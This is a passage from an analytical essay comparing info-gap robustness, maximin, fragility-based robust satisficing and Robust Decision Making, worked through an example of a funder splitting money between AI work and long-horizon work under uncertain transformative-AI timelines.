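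Ben-Haim calls a result of this kind a proxy theorem, because robustness stands in for a probability of success that nobody can calculate. The simplest one, from Ben-Haim's overview of info-gap economics, has these conditions:

- The result of each option depends on a single uncertain number.
- Each option's result moves in only one direction as that number rises.
- The sets of possible values are the same for every option.
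- Each option fails if the error is large enough.

Under these conditions, the more robust option is at least as likely to meet the target under any probability distribution. To see why, suppose both options do better as the number rises. The set at the less robust option's limit reaches down exactly to the lowest value at which that option succeeds. The more robust option also succeeds at that value, and so at every higher one, which means it succeeds wherever the other does.

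The portfolios meet these conditions as long as the funder's choice doesn't itself affect *p*. It might if the AI money paid for a campaign to pause AI development. Suppose *p* would be 0.32 without the campaign and the AI-heavy portfolio lowered it to 0.28. By the payoff table, that portfolio would fall from 4.6 to 4.4 and miss the target because its campaign had worked. (The table leaves out whatever good the pause itself would do.)

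Sniedovich accepts part of this. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory, Review # 10* (2009), he examines a hypothesis from Ben-Haim and three co-authors that doctors who choose the most robust blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes will also have the best chance of keeping the risk of a wrong diagnosis acceptably small. Sniedovich rejects this as a general claim and points out that they could easily have tested it by simulation. But he concedes that in some "trivial degenerate cases" robustness ranks the options correctly even from a very bad estimate. In those cases, he says, the analyst can read the ranking directly from the performance requirement without info-gap theory.

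It is obvious that 0.25 is less than 0.30, but comparisons like this matter to funders. Every mix with more than a third of the budget in AI work fails when *p* is too low, so a funder who has decided to favour AI work always faces this kind of comparison when choosing how strongly to favour it. Which of two such mixes is safer depends only on whether the target is below or above 4.67, so the funder needs the payoffs and a target, but not a timeline forecast.

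### Portfolios that fail in opposite directions

The criticism is much stronger when one option fails if *p* is too low and the other fails if *p* is too high, which happens whenever one mix puts more than a third of the budget into AI work and the other puts in less. The clearest example is again the funder who must put everything into one kind of work, now with a target of 4. AI work meets the target if *p* is at least 0.25, and long-horizon work meets it if *p* is at most 0.5.

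With Ord's forecast of 0.46, the tolerance is 0.21 for AI work and 0.04 for long-horizon work. With the expert panel's forecast of 0.26, it is 0.01 for AI work and 0.24 for long-horizon work. AI work is more robust only if the funder starts from a forecast above 0.375, halfway between the two limits.

Both options succeed when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, so AI work is more likely to meet the target only if *p* is more likely to be above 0.5 than below 0.25. The info-gap sets don't show which is more likely. Sniedovich makes a more general point in his review of the diabetes paper. He argues that if the less robust option succeeds at any value where the more robust one fails, then some probability distribution makes the less robust option the better bet. One example is a distribution that puts all the probability on those values. His argument doesn't affect the diversified portfolio's advantage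 at a target of 4.5, because there is no *p* at which the AI-heavy portfolio meets that target and the diversified one misses it.

Ben-Haim has sometimes claimed too much here. His lecture notes that discuss the Allais puzzle also include a corollary stating that robustness to a single uncertain number is a proxy for the probability of success "for any loss function". The choice between AI work and long-horizon work seems to meet all the corollary's conditions, and it is a counterexample. AI work is more robust from a forecast of 0.46, but if *p* is really 0.2, only long-horizon work meets the target.

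One of his illustrations shows what went wrong. A central bank doesn't know which of two models of the economy is right, and *q* is the probability of the first. The loss from a policy *r* is

*L* = *A*(*r*) + *qB*(*r*)

This has the same form as the funder's problem. Ben-Haim's robustness formula divides by the absolute value of *B*, so it doesn't distinguish policies that fail when *q* is too high from those that fail when *q* is too low. His conclusion is correct for policies whose *B* has the same sign. The proof of the simpler theorem also covers only options that fail in the same direction, although his statement of the theorem omits this restriction.

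Ben-Haim's overview describes a related problem, in which a single option can fail in two opposite directions. A central bank, for example, may want to keep output from going too far above or below the economy's potential. A policy that makes one error less likely tends to make the other more likely, so extra robustness often brings no extra chance of success. He advises the bank to decide which error matters more and guard against that one. A funder choosing between AI work and long-horizon work could follow this advice, but it would first have to decide whether early or late arrival is the greater danger, which is most of the original problem.

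### When robustness matches the chance of success

Ben-Haim is more careful in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2016), an extended version of his *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (2014). In the 2016 paper, he cites work by Lior Davidovitch showing that proxy theorems need very strict conditions.

His main theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition, which he calls coherence, for the two orders to match when a single uncertain number determines the result. Coherence has two parts. The first compares the probabilities that the number stays within each option's limit, which are the options' chances of success. The second compares how much room each option has between its limit and the edge of the set, which works out to be a comparison of their robustness. The theorem is therefore close to a tautology, because its condition amounts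 to the two orders matching. An analyst also needs probabilities to check the first part, and info-gap theory is meant to work without them.

Ben-Haim argues that competition rewards those who happen to choose coherent sets, even if they don't know the probabilities. This includes animals, which choose them unknowingly. Transformative AI will arrive once at most, so funders can't learn from it in this way.

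The theorem is more useful in the special case where the errors in every option's estimate follow the same kind of distribution, differing only in scale, and the analyst knows each option's scale. Robustness is then the number of scale units between the estimate and the target, and the more robust option is more likely to meet the target. The analyst doesn't need to know which kind of distribution it is.

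This could apply to errors in the payoffs. If *p* is exactly 0.6, AI work has an estimated value of 6.8 and long-horizon work 3.6, with error scales of 2 and 1. At a target of 3, their robustness is 1.9 and 0.6. If the errors are normally distributed, their chances of meeting the target are about 97% and 73%. But Ben-Haim's formula assumes that the estimates are in the middle of their distributions. If the estimate for AI work is 3 too high and the other is right, AI work's chance of success is only about 66%, so the less robust option is more likely to meet the target. An equal bias in both estimates, measured in scale units, would leave the order unchanged. Sniedovich's worry is justified here, because a bad starting estimate for one option can reverse the order.

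The choice between AI work and long-horizon work at a target of 4 is similar. If the funder thinks the forecast is as likely to be too high by any given amount as too low by the same amount, AI work is at least as likely to succeed as long-horizon work when the forecast is above 0.375, and long-horizon work is at least as likely to succeed when it is below. The robustness comparison gives the same ranking. If the funder thinks forecasters usually expect AI too late, as they have with benchmarks, the dividing line moves below 0.375.

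### Probability or years

The funder also has to decide what counts as the same amount of error. Suppose the forecast is 0.35 and the target is still 4. AI work meets the target if *p* is up to 0.10 lower than forecast, and long-horizon work meets it if *p* is up to 0.15 higher, so long-horizon work looks more robust.

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the same errors can be measured in years, and a *p* of 0.35 means a median arrival 16.1 years away. AI work fails when the median is more than 24.1 years away, and long-horizon work fails when it is less than 10 years away. AI work therefore tolerates an error of 8.0 years and long-horizon work an error of 6.1 years, so AI work now looks more robust, even though the forecast, payoffs and target have not changed.

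The dividing line is a forecast of 0.375 if the funder measures errors in probability, but about 0.33 if it measures them in years. The AI researchers' forecast of 0.37 falls between the two. From that forecast, the tolerances in probability are almost tied, at 0.12 for AI work and 0.13 for long-horizon work. Measured in years, the tolerance is clearly larger for AI work, at 9.1 years against 5.0 for long-horizon work.

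Sprenger argues that the choice of metric probably affects the outcome, and criticizes the standard literature for often not discussing that choice. When options fail in opposite directions, choosing a metric means judging how large an error in one direction is comparable to a given error in the other. A funder who measures error in years treats a median forecast eight years too early as equal to one eight years too late. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about forecasters, and the funder should make it explicit.

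Measuring tolerance in years instead of probability can't change the order of two options that fail in the same direction. At a target of 4.5, the AI-heavy portfolio tolerates medians up to 19.4 years and the diversified one up to 24.1, so the diversified portfolio is more robust in years as well as in probability. The unit also can't change which portfolio ranks first at a given forecast, but it can change how secure the lead looks. In probability, the AI-heavy portfolio's tolerance from the Metaculus forecast is about five times the diversified portfolio's from the panel's forecast. In years, the tolerances are 11.2 and 5.9, so the AI-heavy portfolio's is less than twice as large.

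### Ben-Haim's replies

Ben-Haim starts from the decision-maker's best estimate. It would be odd to discard that estimate because it is uncertain, since the analysis is meant to find how wrong it can be before the decision fails. He adds in his overview that the answer "reveals nothing about how wrong the analyst in fact is or could be."

The AI-heavy portfolio meets a target of 4.5 if the forecast of 0.6 is too high by no more than 0.30. This holds even if 0.6 is a terrible forecast, which makes it a good reply to the charge of garbage in, garbage out. It doesn't imply that the forecast is good or that the portfolio will succeed.

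Ben-Haim doesn't always keep to this modest reading. A few pages earlier in the same overview, he writes that "large robustness implies confidence in the outcome". Robustness can't justify that confidence if it gives no information about how wrong the analyst is, as the 0.62 from a blog post illustrates. He was more cautious in 1994. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory, Review # 28* (2011) quotes him as saying that the available information doesn't allow anyone to assess the likelihood of failure at a given tolerance with reasonable accuracy.

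Starting from the best available estimate is also harder to justify for AI timelines than for the load on a beam. An engineer usually has one load estimate that everyone on the project accepts, while a funder has several conflicting forecasts and no track record that shows which is best.

Sprenger partly defends methods that start from an estimate. He says they are often "without alternative", and that a typical scenario, even a highly uncertain one, helps people study the consequences of their decisions. Sniedovich replies that a broader analysis can also use a reference point, for example by giving more weight to values near the estimate in an expected utility calculation. He is right, but the funder would then need weights for the possible values.

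### Starting from several forecasts

Sniedovich's frequently asked questions include why info-gap theory prescribes no sensitivity analysis for the estimate itself. A funder can still do one. The table repeats the calculations from five starting forecasts. The last two columns give the AI-heavy portfolio's robustness first and the diversified portfolio's second.

| Starting forecast | Leading portfolio and its ranking robustness | Target 4.5 | Target 5.0 |
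|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Metaculus) | AI-heavy, 0.36 | 0.39, 0.44 | 0.29, 0.19 |
| 0.60 (worked example) | AI-heavy, 0.27 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| 0.46 (Ord) | AI-heavy, 0.13 | 0.16, 0.21 | 0.06, 0 |
| 0.37 (AI researchers) | AI-heavy, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0, 0 |
| 0.26 (expert panel) | Diversified, 0.07 | 0, 0.01 | 0, 0 |

In the target columns, the same portfolio is more robust in every row where either has any robustness. The leading portfolio changes only in the last row. But the AI-heavy portfolio's lead under the AI researchers' forecast is so fragile that, in practice, those researchers and the expert panel nearly agree that the choice is a toss-up.

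A funder could also start from the whole range of forecasts. Ben-Haim's later proxy theorems don't require the sets to shrink to a single estimate, so the smallest set could contain every *p* from 0.26 to 0.69, and larger sets would extend it in both directions. Neither portfolio then has any ranking robustness, because each is ahead for some values of *p* in the smallest set. At a target of 4.0, the AI-heavy portfolio has a robustness of 0.06 and the diversified one can't fail. At a target of 5.0, both fail for some values of *p* in the smallest set.

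Starting from a range avoids favouring one forecaster, but the most pessimistic forecast for AI work then determines the result, regardless of how much is at stake at each end. The AI-heavy portfolio does worse by 0.22 if the panel is right, and the diversified one does worse by 1.07 if Metaculus is right. A funder willing to put weights on the two forecasts should therefore prefer the AI-heavy portfolio if Metaculus deserves more than about 17% of the weight. With the panel's unconditional forecast of about 0.20, this threshold rises to 27%. The weights would have to allow for the two groups' different definitions, but it is easier to judge whether a weight is above 17% than to name one exactly.

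The funder can also publish the break-even condition and let readers supply their own forecasts. With two windows, the condition is that *p* exceeds one third. With the three windows used earlier, write *a* for the probability of arrival within three years and *b* for the probability of arrival in three to ten years. The AI-heavy portfolio is ahead when

2.5*a* + 3*b* > 1

This condition does not include a starting forecast, and it works for forecasts that a single probability would misrepresent. Someone who sees a 38% chance of arrival within three years, and no chance in the following seven, should choose the diversified portfolio. Someone who sees a 34% chance of arrival in three to ten years, and no chance sooner, should choose the AI-heavy portfolio, even though their total probability of arrival within ten years is lower.

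## The objection that info-gap ignores errors far from the estimate

Starting from the nominal forecast of 0.6, the AI-heavy portfolio is twice as robust as the diversified one at a target of 5.0, 0.20 to 0.10. Now suppose early arrival turns out to be impossible. The AI-heavy portfolio is then worth 3 and misses the target by 2, while the diversified portfolio is worth 4 and misses it by 1. The robustness figures give no hint of this, because the calculation for each portfolio stops at the first value of *p* that makes it miss the target. (The payoffs are still the invented ones.)

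Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006, and his central objection is that it ignores errors far from the estimate. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, claims that info-gap robustness is the same thing as the radius of stability, an old measure that covers only the neighbourhood of an estimate, and that it is a simple instance of the maximin rule. The first claim matters more to a funder because it concerns what the robustness figures leave out. The second mostly concerns whether Ben-Haim invented anything new.

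### The radius of stability

A system's radius of stability is the radius of the largest ball around a parameter's nominal value inside which the system always works. *The Mobile Radius of Stability Theorem* compares this definition with Ben-Haim's robustness function, and the two match if "works" means "meets the target". At a target of 5.0, the AI-heavy portfolio's robustness is just the distance from 0.60 to 0.40, where it starts to fail.

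This measure is decades older than info-gap theory. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, quotes a 1957 paper about the distance beyond which external forces sweep stars away, and a 1962 paper about the stability of numerical formulas. Control engineers use the measure to find how far a machine's properties can drift before its control system becomes unstable. Economists and electrical engineers use it to find how much strain a system can take before it starts to break down.

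People in these fields usually want to know about small disturbances to a value they have good reason to trust. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich argues that the measure is unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of possible values is vast and nobody can say which values are more likely. There is then no reason to expect the true value to be near the estimate. His *Frequently Asked Questions* compares the analyst to a treasure hunter who has a bad guess about where in Australia the treasure lies and searches carefully around Melbourne, though it may be in the Simpson Desert.

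AI timelines meet the first condition, since published forecasts of *p* disagree widely. Whether the range is vast depends on how the funder measures it. An error of up to 0.20 in either direction covers every *p* from 0.4 to 0.8, which is two fifths of all possible probabilities. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, the same tolerance is about six years on either side of a median of 7.6 years, a tiny part of a scale with no upper limit. The payoffs in the example depend only on *p*, so the funder can check the rest of the range by hand.

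### Beyond the first failure

Ben-Haim argues that his method is not local because the family of sets usually expands without limit. But the robustness of one portfolio at one target depends only on the sets up to its first failure, so extending the family beyond that point does not change it. *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls the area outside those sets "No Man's Land".

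In the worked example, suppose one funder learns that *p* can't be below 0.35, so the AI-heavy portfolio beats the diversified one in every possible case. Another funder thinks *p* could be as low as zero, where the AI-heavy portfolio is worse by 1. At a target of 5.0, both funders calculate the same two robustness figures, 0.20 and 0.10.

A better defence for Ben-Haim is that an analyst should draw the whole robustness curve. The curves show a funder that the AI-heavy portfolio has a robustness of 0.50 at a target of 3.5, so it can fall below that target, while the diversified portfolio can't. The objection is stronger against the rule of picking a target and choosing the most robust option than against the curves.

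The curves still don't show how much of the range is safe, because they give only the worst result at each distance from the forecast. Sniedovich draws two decisions with the same robustness, one of which meets its requirement over a much larger area. A funder who must put everything into one kind of work can face the same situation. With a target of 4 and a forecast of 0.375, both kinds of work have a robustness of 0.125, but AI work meets the target over three quarters of the range from 0 to 1 (any *p* of at least 0.25) and long-horizon work over half of it (any *p* of at most 0.5).

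From a forecast of 0.35, long-horizon work is the more robust choice. Yet AI work meets the target under all five of the forecasts used earlier as starting points, from 0.26 to 0.69, while long-horizon work misses it under the two highest. A funder who had looked at the whole list would probably not call long-horizon work the safer option. (AI work isn't safe everywhere either, since it would miss the target under the expert panel's unconditional figure of about 0.20.)

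The AI-heavy and diversified portfolios avoid this problem because each fails only when *p* is too low. We can therefore work out from each portfolio's robustness every value of *p* at which it succeeds. The same is true of Ben-Haim's beam, because if one uniform load breaks it, any heavier uniform load will too.

What the figure still leaves out is the size of the failure, which matters little for a beam but a lot for a funder.

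### Is info-gap a kind of maximin?

The mathematician Abraham Wald proposed maximin in 1939 as a way to decide without probabilities. It treats a decision as a game against a hostile opponent, usually called Nature, who moves second and picks the state of the world that is worst for the option chosen. The decision-maker therefore chooses the option whose worst result is best.

To turn info-gap into such a game, let the decision-maker choose both an option *q* and a horizon *h*. Nature then picks any *u* in the set *U*(*h*), and the score is

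*S*(*q*, *h*, *u*) = *h* if *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r*, and −∞ if not

The decision-maker wants a large *h*, but a large *h* gives Nature more ways to make the option miss its target. The best score the decision-maker can guarantee is

max over *q* and *h* of [ min *S*(*q*, *h*, *u*) over all *u* in *U*(*h*) ]

which equals the robustness of the most robust option.

The two portfolios can play this game at a target of 5.0:

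1. The funder chooses the AI-heavy portfolio and an *h* of 0.15. Nature can push *p* down to 0.45, where the portfolio is worth 5.25. The target is met and the score is 0.15.
2. The funder tries an *h* of 0.25. Nature pushes *p* down to 0.35, the portfolio is worth 4.75, and the score is minus infinity.
3. The largest *h* that survives is 0.20. For the diversified portfolio it is 0.10.

So the funder should choose the AI-heavy portfolio with an *h* of 0.20, which is also the info-gap answer. Sniedovich's own version in the *Frequently Asked Questions* scores a failure as zero instead of minus infinity. The two versions agree whenever some option meets the target at the nominal forecast. If none does, his version gives a robustness of zero, which is Ben-Haim's convention, and the other gives minus infinity.

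Ben-Haim's main answer is that maximin needs a known worst case and info-gap doesn't. He argues that someone who can't say how wrong an estimate might be can't apply maximin, but can still name the lowest acceptable result and find the option that tolerates the most error. This difference matters in practice, but it doesn't help him much in the worked example, where both portfolios have a known worst case, a *p* of zero.

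A worst case can also exist when uncertainty is unlimited. Sniedovich points out that the sine function never goes below −1, however large its input. The median arrival date has no upper limit, but the AI-heavy portfolio is never worth less than 3. Ben-Haim's answer works better for errors in the payoffs, because nobody knows the least that AI work could yield, and it might even do harm.

Ben-Haim also argues that the two rules can't be identical because they sometimes choose differently, as they can when robustness curves cross. Sniedovich replies that such comparisons use a maximin model that leaves out the target. He makes this complaint about a 2008 paper by Davidovitch and Ben-Haim on profiling for crime reduction, which compares a model that minimises the worst loss with an info-gap model that maximises the error at which the loss stays under a limit. These are different problems, so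 their different answers are unsurprising, and Davidovitch and Ben-Haim could have put the limit into the first model.

Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer as a maximin player. Someone who sees the funder choose the AI-heavy portfolio could suppose the funder expects an error of at most 0.20 and wants the best guarantee. But a funder who thinks the forecast could be 0.40 too high can't adopt a different belief just to make the guarantee look acceptable. This seems right, and it doesn't conflict with Sniedovich's theorem, which is about the form of the calculation.

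Sniedovich is right on the formal point. Every step of an info-gap calculation finds the worst case in a set, so Ben-Haim was wrong to write that it is "emphatically not a worst-case analysis". But calling info-gap a maximin model is of little use to a funder, because how cautious a maximin model is depends on what Nature may choose and what the score measures. Sniedovich's general form of maximin even includes choosing the portfolio with the highest expected value at the nominal forecast, if 0.6 is the only value Nature can pick. That does not make maximising expected value a pessimistic rule.

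The 2022 review also gives a stricter definition of a "Wald-type" model, in which Nature can choose from all the values that are possible given the decision. In the info-gap game, the decision-maker picks *h* and Nature has to stay within it. Choosing an *h* of 0.20 doesn't make larger errors impossible, so the game doesn't seem to fit the definition. If it did, Nature could choose from the whole range, and the analysis would no longer be local. Sniedovich's claim that info-gap is a Wald-type model is therefore in some tension with his claim that it is local, and the claim about locality is worth keeping over the other.

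Something similar happens with Ben-Haim's criticisms of maximin, which are that preparing for the worst can be needlessly expensive, and that the worst usually happens rarely and so is poorly understood. Sniedovich answers that these criticisms must apply to info-gap too, if info-gap is maximin. But the criticisms are about preparing for the far end of a fixed range, and info-gap avoids them only by ignoring the far end.

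### Measuring the size of the miss

Operations researchers have developed a method that keeps the target but considers the whole range of possible errors. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2021) credits the idea of robust satisficing to Schwartz and his co-authors, but replaces the largest tolerable error with a "fragility" measure. The decision-maker accepts that the result may miss the target if the forecast is wrong, and tries to keep the miss small in proportion to the error.

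They write the measure for costs. For payoffs, the fragility of a portfolio is the smallest *k*, no less than zero, for which

target − expected value ≤ *k* × (distance from the forecast)

under every possible probability distribution. Long and colleagues mostly use the Wasserstein distance, but with two windows the simplest distance is the amount of misplaced probability, |*p* − 0.6|.

If the forecast is too high by *h*, the AI-heavy portfolio misses a target of 5.0 by 5*h* − 1. Its shortfall per unit of error is 5 − 1/*h*, which rises with *h* and is largest at *h* = 0.6, where early arrival is impossible. The portfolio misses by 2 there, so its fragility is 2/0.6, or 3.33. The diversified portfolio misses by 2*h* − 0.2, so its fragility, calculated the same way, is 1/0.6, or 1.67. It is half as fragile, so the preference at this target reverses.

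| Performance target | Fragility, AI-heavy | Fragility, diversified | Less fragile | More robust by info-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.67 | 0 | Diversified | Diversified |
| 4.5 | 2.50 | 0.83 | Diversified | Diversified |
| 5.0 | 3.33 | 1.67 | Diversified | AI-heavy |
| 5.5 | 4.17 | Infinite | AI-heavy | AI-heavy |

The diversified portfolio becomes infinitely fragile once the target exceeds 5.2, its value at the nominal forecast, because it then misses the target even when the error is zero, and no multiple of zero is as large as the shortfall. Raising the target from 5.2 to 5.21 therefore changes the diversified portfolio from clearly the less fragile of the two to the worst possible choice by this measure.

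The figures in the table also depend entirely on the results at *p* = 0. The ratio is largest there for both portfolios, so each fragility is the miss at *p* = 0 divided by 0.6. Fragility in this example therefore depends on the failure furthest from the nominal forecast, whereas info-gap robustness depends on the nearest one. As long as both portfolios meet the target at the nominal forecast, ranking them by fragility is the same as ranking them by their worst results. Ben-Haim's objection to basing a decision on an extreme and poorly understood case applies here.

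A funder might reasonably exclude the most extreme cases. The lowest *p* derived from the AI researchers' answers was 0.09, for the automation of every occupation. If *p* can't be lower than that, the fragilities at a target of 5.0 are 3.04 for the AI-heavy portfolio and 1.61 for the diversified one, so the diversified portfolio still looks better. The AI-heavy portfolio is less fragile than the diversified one only if the funder rules out every *p* below one third, the break-even probability. A funder using the measure therefore still has to decide whether *p* could be below one third.

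The two methods disagree even more when every mix is available. At a target of 5.0 with constant returns, info-gap favours putting everything into AI work, which has a robustness of 0.23 and a fragility of 5. The least fragile mix has 44% in AI work and a fragility of 1.25. It is worth exactly 5.0 at the nominal forecast, so its info-gap robustness is zero. If *p* is 0.59, this mix misses the target by only about 0.01. If *p* is zero, it misses by 0.75, compared with 3 for AI work alone.

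Whether info-gap or fragility is the better guide depends on why the funder has a target. If anything below 5.0 is a failure and the size of the miss doesn't matter, as with a beam that either holds or breaks, info-gap is better. If 5.0 is a rough standard and a miss of 0.01 is harmless, fragility is better. Most funders are probably closer to the second case.

The other half of Sniedovich's criticism still applies to fragility, because the measure starts from an estimate. With Ord's forecast of 0.46 as the estimate, the diversified portfolio is worth 4.92, which is below the target of 5.0, so its fragility is infinite. The AI-heavy portfolio's fragility is 4.35. The preference reverses again, although the payoffs and the target haven't changed.

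Long and colleagues designed the method for decisions with some past data, such as a year of weekly records. An option that looks best on past data tends to disappoint later, partly because luck helped it look best (the optimizer's curse). They tested the method on a portfolio problem and a network lot-sizing problem (deciding how much stock to hold across connected sites), and found that its solutions did better on new data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) goes further by checking a policy on cases held back from the original analysis, which gives a bound on the probability of missing the target. Funders can't run either test for transformative AI, so for them the fragility figure only describes the payoffs.

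### Info-gap and Robust Decision Making

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* discusses a study in which Hall, Lempert and colleagues compared info-gap with Robust Decision Making (RDM), which covers a wide range of futures from the start. They used each method to evaluate alternative greenhouse gas emissions paths when the climate might respond abruptly after crossing a threshold. This is a hard test for a local method because results near the best estimate may provide little information about what happens beyond the threshold.

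A simple version of the same comparison for the two portfolios treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as an equally weighted possible future. The AI-heavy portfolio meets a target of 5.0 in 60% of these futures and the diversified one in 50%. RDM analysts more often look at regret, the shortfall from the best available option. With only these two portfolios as options, the AI-heavy portfolio's largest regret is 1, when *p* is 0, and the diversified portfolio's is 2, when *p* is 1.

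| Method, at a target of 5.0 | AI-heavy | Diversified | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-gap robustness | 0.20 | 0.10 | AI-heavy |
| Share of futures that meet the target | 60% | 50% | AI-heavy |
| Largest regret | 1 | 2 | AI-heavy |
| Worst result | 3 | 4 | Diversified |
| Fragility | 3.33 | 1.67 | Diversified |

Looking at the whole range therefore doesn't automatically favour the diversified portfolio. Counting futures and measuring regret both cover every *p* from 0 to 1, and both favour the AI-heavy portfolio, as info-gap does. The diversified portfolio wins only under the two methods that judge a portfolio by what happens when early arrival is impossible. Sniedovich is right that the info-gap calculation ignores that case, but a funder who takes it into account can still prefer the AI-heavy portfolio, because the diversified one loses more when early arrival is certain than the AI-heavy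 one loses when it is impossible.

The 60% and 50% depend on giving every value of *p* the same weight, but the AI-heavy portfolio would do at least as well as the diversified one under any weights, because it meets this target wherever the diversified one does. The weights can change the order when one option fails at low values of *p* and the other at high values. For the funder who must choose one kind of work at a target of 4, equal weights favour AI work, 75% to 50%, but putting most of the weight on low values of *p* could reverse that.

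### How people have used info-gap

Ecologists have used info-gap theory a good deal, for example to plan surveys, and some have become wary of it. In a 2013 review of its use in ecology, which Sniedovich quotes at length, Hayes and colleagues list four concerns:

- The results are sensitive to the initial estimate.
- The analysis is local.
- The analyst's choice of error model is arbitrary.
- Users bring in ideas about plausibility that the theory doesn't support.

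They advise ecologists not to treat info-gap as the default method for severe uncertainty. They don't reject it altogether, but ask anyone who uses it to explain why it should give useful answers in their case.

There is good evidence for the concern about plausibility. Burgman and colleagues wrote in 2008 that info-gap theory looks for the decisions "most likely to achieve a minimally acceptable (satisfactory) outcome". Rout and colleagues recommended it in 2009 to managers who wish to minimise the chance of unacceptably large costs. An info-gap model contains no probabilities, although Ben-Haim's theorems about the probability of success may have encouraged the confusion.

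A 2009 report for the UK's environment department, also quoted in the review, made a related mistake in criticising info-gap. It objected to using the method to manage flood risk on the grounds that the method assumes futures become less likely the further they are from the estimate. The mathematics doesn't assume this. But a planner who prefers one flood defence to another because it tolerates a slightly larger error is probably assuming it, so the objection describes how people use the method more accurately than it describes the method itself.

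Hine and Hall (2010) describe info-gap more modestly, as an "extended and structured sensitivity analysis of preference orderings between options". Most of Sniedovich's criticism doesn't count against this description, since a sensitivity analysis is allowed to start from an estimate and doesn't have to identify the best decision. But they also call it a comprehensive search of the possibilities, and Sniedovich is right to object to that, because the search for a single robustness figure ends at the first failure.

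Ben-Haim has also recommended using a variety of methods, because no single one suits every form of uncertainty. Hayes and colleagues ask for an explanation, which for the two portfolios is that both fail in the same direction, so the robustness figures leave out none of the cases in which a portfolio meets the target. A funder who uses these figures should still publish each portfolio's value at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 beside them.
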